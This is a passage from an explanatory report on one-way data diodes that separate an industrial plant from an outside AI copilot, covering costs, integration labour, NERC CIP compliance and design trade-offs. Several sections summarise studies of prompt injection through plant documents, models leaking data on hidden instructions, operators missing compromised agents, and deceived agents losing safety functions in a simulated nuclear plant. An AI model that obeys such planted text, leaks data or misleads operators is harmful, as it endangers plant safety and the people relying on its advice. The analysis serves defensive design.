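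Across all attack types, the success rate was 89.7% against the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model, for which the paper gives two different version names. But the Claude model accepted false information in 45% of trials across the six tasks. If each model had the same number of trials, it must have done much worse on work orders, because the attack could average 97% there only by succeeding more than 80% of the time against every model.

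These results are limited because the documents were synthetic, the researchers detected success by searching for telltale text, and three of the five models were small. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but even a better model can't always determine which of two vibration readings is true, so the copilot needs a second source.

An owner can reduce the danger by exporting codes instead of text. If the plant sends only "alarm 417" and the outside software looks up the meaning in its own list, the message cannot carry an instruction. This works for alarms and measurements but is harder for operators' notes, because their value lies in the free text.

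The effects of a successful attack depend on what the copilot can do outside the plant. If it can only answer questions, the attack produces a wrong answer. If it can also create maintenance orders or send emails, the attack may trigger those too. In either case, the copilot still cannot change the pump's setpoint.

### Leaks

A one-way link does not protect data that has already left the plant. Someone who breaks into the replica historian can read every exported measurement without accessing the control network.

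The copilot can also leak data itself. In 58% of trials in the experiment by Watson and colleagues, instructions hidden in documents made the models disclose information they should have withheld or copy it elsewhere. A copilot that can open web pages or send messages could pass such information to an outsider. Restricting its outside connections to the model vendor's address makes this harder.

An intruder already inside the plant could also misuse the outward link by hiding data in the spare digits of ordinary-looking measurements. One digit a second amounts to about 36 kilobytes a day, which is too little for a large database but enough for a list of passwords. A fixed export list would stop bulk copying but probably not data hidden this way.

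### The operator as a return path

The last return path is the operator. If the copilot recommends a flow of 90 and the operator enters it into the control system, the copilot's output has reached the pump. The advice may be wrong because the model made a mistake, a sensor failed or somebody planted an instruction in a log. No network device can distinguish this setpoint from one the operator worked out alone.

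People often fail to notice when an AI system is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. The nine scenarios included choosing job applicants, handling email and reviewing software. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Control room operators may do better because they have procedures, alarms and colleagues to help them, but the study gives no reason to assume they will catch most bad advice.

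Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and make checking easy. A copilot could display the live sensor value that would confirm or contradict its advice, or name the gauge to check. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who no longer knows what a normal flow looks like also can't judge a recommendation to change the flow.

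The architecture still provides some protection when the operator believes the copilot. The copilot can act only by persuading a person, who may ask a colleague or notice that the pump sounds wrong. Typing a new setpoint also takes that person several seconds, while a program with a write path could send hundreds of commands in the same time. If the operator enters 150, the PLC rejects it because it exceeds the plant's own limits. If the operator enters 80 and something overheats, the safety system can still shut the process down, because the copilot cannot disable it.

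*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what can happen when no person stands between an AI and the plant's controls. It put teams of language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant and replayed 149 attack sessions in which outsiders sent them deceptive messages. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function. The simulator was a simplified text model, so these figures don't predict accidents at a real plant. The agents could also act on the plant directly, whereas a read-only copilot that received the same messages would still have had to convince an operator.

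The slower pace of human action is less reassuring when many plants use the same copilot. If a cloud service gives the same bad advice to 30 sites in one morning, operators at all 30 can act on it within the hour. An owner with several sites could try a major recommendation at one of them first.

The protection also depends on the operator having time to think. An "accept" button that sends the copilot's recommendation straight to the PLC gives software a route back into the control network, and the operator may end up approving recommendations without really checking them. Typing the value is slower, but it gives the operator one more chance to question it.

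### Which threats the link stops

The table assumes that the one-way link is intact, points outward and carries the copilot's data.

| Threat | Effect of the one-way link | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot sends a command to the PLC | Stopped | Checks that no other path exists |
| An intruder on the business network attacks the controllers through the link | Stopped | The same checks |
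| Malware already inside waits for orders from outside | Stopped on this link | A search for other connections |
| An intruder plans an attack without live access to the plant | Slowed | Monitoring, and stored copies of approved logic |
| An operator follows bad advice from the copilot | Slowed, because a person has to act | Independent readings, PLC limits and a separate safety system |
| A USB stick or laptop carries malware in | Untouched | Scanning, and laptops that stay on site |
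| A supplier's signed update contains malware | Untouched | Tests before installation, and a way to restore the old version |
| Someone connects through a forgotten modem or radio | Untouched | Cable tracing and radio surveys |
| A remote support session or inward link carries a harmful command | Untouched | Limits on what may enter, and staff who can cut the connection |
| A compromised device sends false measurements | Untouched | Comparison with other sensors |
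| Text in a log contains instructions for the copilot | Untouched | Codes instead of text, and few tools for the copilot |
| Exported plant data leaks | Untouched | A short export list, access controls and contracts |

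## What one-way designs cost

To install a one-way link, an owner has to buy the equipment, and engineers have to spend time connecting it to the plant's servers. The plant also loses every function that needs data from outside. In return, some owners have less to prove to auditors.

### Equipment prices

Vendors rarely publish prices. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* has a section on cost but gives no figure. In *Sole Source Requirement with Canary Communications*, a US Navy request for data diodes, NAWCAD promises to keep any price list confidential.

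The few public cost figures come mostly from government bodies. SERDP-ESTCP, a US military research programme, says a data diode often costs more than $100,000 per connection. It also tested a simpler device made by Fend that costs one twentieth as much, or about $5,000. The higher figure is undated, and the programme had some reason to emphasize it because it was trying to show the value of a cheaper product.

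Digital Marketplace's *Forecpoint / Everfox Data Diodes*, a listing in the UK government's purchasing catalogue, gives a price of £34,368 a unit. The system also requires two servers, which the price may not include. The supplier suggests splitting traffic across several diodes for reliability, and two would cost £68,736. CanadaBuys' *Cross Domain Transfer Hardware and TTC* records a 2026 contract worth 92,197 Canadian dollars for hardware and software that move data between networks, but doesn't say whether the equipment is one-way.

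The optics account for little of this cost, since Story and den Besten built a working link from $70 of parts. Buyers pay mainly for software, certification and support. For example, a tender on BidNet Direct for one of Owl's products specifies a send-only server, a receive-only server and separate programs for different kinds of transfer. That model carries up to 26 Mbit/s, so our example plant, with 40 Mbit/s of measurements, would need a faster model or have to export fewer measurements.

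Support is a continuing expense. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the western United States, renews software support for its Owl data diodes every year, according to Govly's *Award for OWL Cyber Defense Data Diode Software Support Renewal* (2026), which gives no price. The Everfox diode in the UK catalogue stops passing data when the contract ends. The pump would keep running, but the replica historian would receive no new data until the owner renewed the contract or replaced the device.

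Firewalls can be expensive too. City staff in Fresno, California, asked the council to approve up to $336,087 for firewalls, materials and installation to separate the city water utility's control network. That project covers much more than one connection, so its price doesn't show that a diode would cost less.

### Integration labour

Each type of server needs its own replication software. A program that copies a historian has to handle its query language, timestamps and state tables, and none of that work helps with an alarm server. Niedermaier describes database replication across a diode as vendor-specific. According to Security Wizardry's *Waterfall One-Way*, Waterfall's gateway passes only the protocols that someone has set up on it. This keeps out unexpected traffic but adds work whenever the plant wants to export a new kind of data.

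The copilot for our cooling pump needs four exports: historian records, alarm logs, control logic files and detailed vibration recordings. If the historian's vendor releases a new version, engineers may have to update the matching software on both sides of the link. They have to bring the plant-side update in on scanned media and wait for planned work to install it.

Adding a tag also requires work inside the plant. Suppose an engineer wants the copilot to consider the temperature of the pump's motor. With a two-way connection, an administrator could let the copilot's account read that tag, and the copilot could query last year's values within minutes. With a one-way link, someone in the plant has to add the tag to the export, check that the replica has a matching definition and send the old values. If the plant approves such changes once a week, the engineer may wait a week for an answer.

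Exporting every tag from the start avoids most of these delays. However, some historian licences charge by the number of tags, and a larger replica gives an intruder more to steal.

Faults take longer to find because nobody can test the whole route from one end. Suppose a plant engineer renames the vibration tag and forgets to update the export. The plant-side software may report normal operation, and the outside software still receives heartbeats. The only symptom is that one tag has stopped changing. On an ordinary network, a technician at the replica could query the historian and quickly find the new name. With a one-way gateway, two people, one on each side, have to compare record counts at each step, usually by phone, until they find where the readings disappear.

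A rough calculation shows how this labour adds up. Suppose each of the four exports takes 40 hours to set up and test, and the system then needs two hours of attention a week. In an order published in the Federal Register (2026), the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) values an hour of compliance work at $85. At that rate:

Setting up: 4 × 40 hours × $85 = $13,600

Ten years of upkeep: 10 × 52 × 2 hours × $85 = $88,400

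The total of $102,000 is about the price of a $100,000 gateway. A firewall also takes labour to maintain, so only part of the labour is an extra cost of the one-way design.

### Functions that can't cross the link

Some functions need a return path, however much the owner spends on integration:

| Function | What has to enter the plant | What the plant can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic setpoint optimization | New setpoints | An operator types them in |
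| Live queries for data that isn't exported | The query | Someone adds the data to the export |
| Remote maintenance | Keystrokes and files | Plant staff follow advice by phone |
| Central patching | Updates and requests for status | Staff bring updates in on scanned media |
| Restoring a central backup | The backup files | Staff keep a second copy inside the plant |
| A copilot that edits control logic | New programs | An engineer checks and loads each change |

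Inward links and gateways that can change direction restore some of these functions, but each provides a return path.

A company with many sites loses a lot when it can't patch centrally. A patch server normally queries each computer for its installed software, sends the missing updates and checks that they have installed. With an outward link, the plant can still send out its list of installed software, so staff at headquarters can see what is missing. Scott includes patch management among the tasks that suit data diodes, but delivering updates through a diode would require one pointing into the plant.

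A copilot that edits control logic loses less than the table suggests, because it can do most of its work outside the plant. With an exported copy of the logic, it can write a new rule for the pump, run it on a simulator and correct the mistakes over many rounds. Only the final version has to enter the plant, and a careful engineer would want to check that version anyway.

Remote maintenance is hardest to replace at sites without staff. If nobody is there to take the vendor's call, someone has to travel to the site for each repair. Small reactors whose owners want to run them remotely have the same problem.

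### An optimizer that changes setpoints every five minutes

An optimizer is software that looks for the setpoints that do a job at the lowest cost. Suppose one runs outside our plant and calculates a new cooling-water flow every five minutes. That makes 12 changes an hour, or 288 a day. If an operator takes two minutes to read, check and enter each one:

288 × 2 minutes = 576 minutes, or 9.6 hours a day

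Typing in setpoints every five minutes would take up 40% of one operator position staffed around the clock. Hourly changes, at two minutes each, would take 48 minutes a day, which is more realistic, but the optimizer would respond more slowly to weather and demand. If the operator mistypes one value in a thousand, the five-minute schedule produces about two wrong setpoints a week and the hourly schedule about one every six weeks.

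Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported in 2018 that operators at Google's data centres had found an earlier system's cooling recommendations useful but too much work to carry out by hand. Google then let the software control the cooling directly, within safety limits, using new sensor data every five minutes. Cooling efficiency improved by about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. In 2022, Google and DeepMind reported smaller energy savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials at two other facilities.

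The developers made these measurements themselves, on cooling systems for buildings, which may have more room for improvement than a well-tuned industrial process. The baseline was earlier methods of control, not hourly advice that an operator follows, so a plant with a one-way link would probably lose only part of such a saving.

To estimate the value for our plant, suppose the whole cooling system draws 500 kW on average, electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and automatic optimization saves 10%:

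500 kW × 10% × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = $43,800 a year

If operators making hourly changes by hand achieve half of this, the one-way link costs the plant $21,900 a year in lost savings. Entering the changes also takes 292 hours of operator time a year, worth $24,820 at $85 an hour. If the operator is already on shift, this adds nothing to the wage bill, but it takes 48 minutes a day that other work may need.

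The owner may be able to recover more of the saving without a return path. The outside optimizer could calculate a table of the best flow for each combination of weather and load, and an engineer could check it and install it in the PLC once a month. The PLC would then look up the right flow every few seconds. This works when the best setpoint depends on a few measurements and changes predictably, but less well when equipment wears quickly or the optimizer has to combine dozens of measurements.

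### One-way links under the power-grid rules

A one-way link can also save money on compliance. The best-documented case is the North American electricity industry, where owners of large power stations, transmission equipment and control centres must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and FERC approves them for the United States. Owners rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, depending on how much misuse of the systems could harm the grid. That rating determines which controls apply, as FERC explains in the Federal Register (2024).

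Many requirements also depend on whether a system has external routable connectivity. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) includes the definition now in force. A system has this connectivity if a device outside its electronic security perimeter, the logical border around its network, can access it "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection". A routable protocol can carry messages from one network to another, as internet traffic does.

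A system whose only outside connection is a one-way link out of the plant has no external routable connectivity, because that requires a bidirectional connection. Each requirement in NERC's standards has a column of applicable systems, and NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2021) describes external routable connectivity as a "scoping mechanism" in that column. Where the column covers only medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity, a medium-impact plant behind such a one-way link is exempt from the requirement.

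The standard CIP-005 requires all external routable connectivity to pass through an identified access point. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Advantage NERC CIP Compliance* (2019) argues that a diode leaves no such connectivity, which follows from the definition of the term. But Owl also describes data diodes as approved by NERC, which is an overstatement because the definition covers connections and doesn't approve products.

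The definition will change soon, but the change won't affect one-way links. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised standards, 4 new definitions and 18 revised ones, mainly to let owners run several virtual computers on shared hardware. The revised wording refers to access through the perimeter but still requires a bidirectional connection. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, 2028 as the starting date, although the order's wording could also mean July 1. Owners may switch as early as late November 2026.

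### How large the exemption is

Vendors give very different figures for the exemption, even when they come from the same company:

| Claim | Where Waterfall makes it |
|---|---|
| 37 of 125 requirements, or about 30% | Waterfall Security's *Comply with OT / industrial security standards and regulations* |
| Over 35% | Waterfall Security, in a list of recommendations from government and industry bodies |
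| Nearly 40% of just over 100 requirements | Waterfall Security's *NERC CIP V5 Standards and Unidirectional Network Protection* |

Changes in the standards over the years may explain some of the difference. All three figures are consistent with the definition in principle, but none applies to every plant, because the saving depends on the impact rating.

High-impact systems benefit less from one-way links. According to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2024), FERC wanted traffic inside the perimeter monitored for all high-impact systems, but only for medium-impact systems with external routable connectivity. A one-way link could therefore spare a medium-impact power station the cost of this monitoring, but not a high-impact control centre.

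For low-impact systems, a one-way link may count as a way to meet the rules rather than an exemption from them. NERC's *Consideration of Issues and Directives* (2016) treats any security break between a low-impact system and the outside as another form of access control, not as a test of whether connectivity exists. A newer standard, CIP-003-11, adds protection for remote logins and detection of malicious traffic at low-impact sites with external routable connectivity. FERC, which approved the standard in the Federal Register (2026), expects it to cost small owners $33,938 each. A site with no remote logins and no inbound traffic should have less to do, but its owner would still need to explain the arrangement to an auditor.

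OPSWAT's *Data Diodes and NERC CIP* makes a weaker case, citing an exemption from "21 out of 26 rules in some NRC contexts" as a benefit under the CIP standards. Waterfall gives the same count for the NRC's perimeter rules. NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-005-6*, an older version of the perimeter standard, exempts systems that the NRC regulates under its cybersecurity rule, so the count doesn't show what an owner saves under CIP.

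OPSWAT also claims that a diode helps owners avoid documenting configuration changes, because there are no firewall rules to change. But the plant still has to document changes to its control equipment, and the gateway has its own settings. Its third claim is that a diode fits the rules on protecting information, since only designated data can cross. This is true of what leaves the plant, but a one-way link does not protect a network drawing that staff export by mistake.

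The saving in audit evidence is more convincing, because an auditor can inspect the hardware instead of reviewing every firewall rule that lets traffic in. A read-only replica also involves no remote logins to record. MRO, a regional reliability organization, asks owners in its *Recommendation to Industry on NERC Level 2 Alert* to record each remote connection from outside the United States, including the organization and country. A copilot vendor with support staff abroad could add to those records if it logged in to the plant, but not if it only queried the replica.

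FERC estimates that updating documents for ten of the revised standards would take an affected owner about 577 hours over three years and cost $49,045. If a one-way link removed 30% of that work, the owner would save about $14,700, much less than the price of a conventional gateway. Operating the controls costs more than updating the documents, so the full saving could be several times larger. Even so, an owner should count which requirements a gateway would remove at that plant before buying one for the exemption alone.

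### Running the model inside the control network

An owner can recover some of the lost functions by installing the AI model inside the control network. A copilot there can query any tag on demand, including values that nobody exported, and can load new logic if the owner allows it. An optimizer can write a setpoint every five minutes without an operator. But remote maintenance and central patching still need a return path, because those services come from outside the plant.

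The model needs its own hardware. A language model stores its knowledge in numbers called parameters, and a model with 70 billion of them needs:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes of memory

Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. One graphics processor can hold the compressed model, while the full version needs several. The assistant that Fu and Gabriel built runs on a single on-site server, so a narrow task may not need much hardware. An optimizer for one cooling system can be far smaller and may run on an ordinary industrial computer.

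Prices for AI equipment in control networks are even harder to find than prices for diodes. The City of Pasadena valued a Dragos security appliance, which uses AI to protect a utility's control network, at $201,000 with two years of support. The appliance monitors for intruders and doesn't answer engineers' questions, so the figure is only a rough guide to what such specialized equipment can cost.

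Updates are the larger difficulty. A model in a vendor's cloud improves without any work at the plant, but a model inside the control network stays the same until somebody carries in a new one, along with the software that runs it, on scanned media. A virus scanner can't determine whether a 35-gigabyte model gives worse advice than the old one or behaves differently when it reads a certain phrase, so the plant has to test each version on questions with known answers before using it. But a model that never changes by itself is easier to test thoroughly, and engineers know which version gave each answer.

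When the model runs on the plant side of the one-way link, the link no longer physically prevents it from writing to the PLC, and only software barriers remain. The link still keeps an outside intruder from reaching the model over that connection, but it can't prevent a harmful write if the model makes a mistake, follows an instruction hidden in a log, or was delivered with malicious software.

Under the CIP standards, this arrangement keeps the plant free of external routable connectivity, but the AI server adds compliance duties. NERC's definitions give a device inside the perimeter the highest impact rating of any system there, even if the device does nothing important. The server also counts as critical equipment if its misuse could harm grid operation within 15 minutes. A model that can stop a large generator's cooling pump might meet that test.

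An owner could put a small optimizer inside the plant to adjust one setpoint within limits that the PLC enforces, and keep the language-model copilot outside, where it reads from the replica historian. At worst, the optimizer would choose a poor flow within the permitted range. The copilot, which reads free text and is much harder to test, would have no path to the pump through the link.

### When each design pays

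The cost of a wrong write matters most. Suppose a bad setpoint that passes the PLC's limits would stop our power station for a day and cost $2 million. Automatic optimization earns $21,900 a year more than hourly changes by hand. The extra earnings cover the risk only if such a stop happens less than once in:

$2,000,000 ÷ $21,900 ≈ 91 years

A few years of experience can't establish that a new AI system is that reliable, so this owner has good reason to keep the one-way link and let operators enter the changes. At a plant where the same mistake costs $20,000, automatic control pays even if it goes wrong almost every year. This calculation doesn't apply where a wrong write could injure someone. Such a plant needs an independent safety system whichever design the owner chooses, and a one-way link if the safety system might not act in time.

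An optimizer that has to react within minutes needs to be inside the plant or have a return path. Speed matters less for questions about bearing wear.

Size and staffing affect how easily an owner can bear the expense and extra work of a one-way design. A refinery can spread the cost of a $100,000 gateway over thousands of measurements, and it has operators on site at all hours to take calls and enter setpoints. A small waterworks with two engineers may have neither the money nor the time. Niedermaier advises against data diodes where the cost is too high for the level of risk.

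| Design | Wrong write | Speed | Plant and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway, copilot outside | Very costly or dangerous | Delays of seconds to days are acceptable | Large plant with staff on site |
| Low-cost one-way device, copilot outside | Costly or dangerous | Delays are acceptable | Small site that exports a few simple measurements |
| One-way gateway, small optimizer inside, copilot outside | Limited by the PLC and the safety system | Setpoints must change within minutes | Control engineers who can test the optimizer |
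| One-way gateway, copilot inside with a read-only account | Moderate, and the plant can recover | Engineers need live answers from any tag | Staff who can maintain and test an AI server |
| Firewall, copilot outside with a read-only account | Cheap to correct | Frequent changes or remote repairs | Few or no staff on site, with skilled administrators elsewhere |

The last design suits many unmanned sites because their owners need remote access anyway. However, the Polish wind and solar farms were such sites, and the attackers got in through the remote access devices. An owner who saves money by not buying a gateway for such a site should spend some of it on the people who maintain the firewall.
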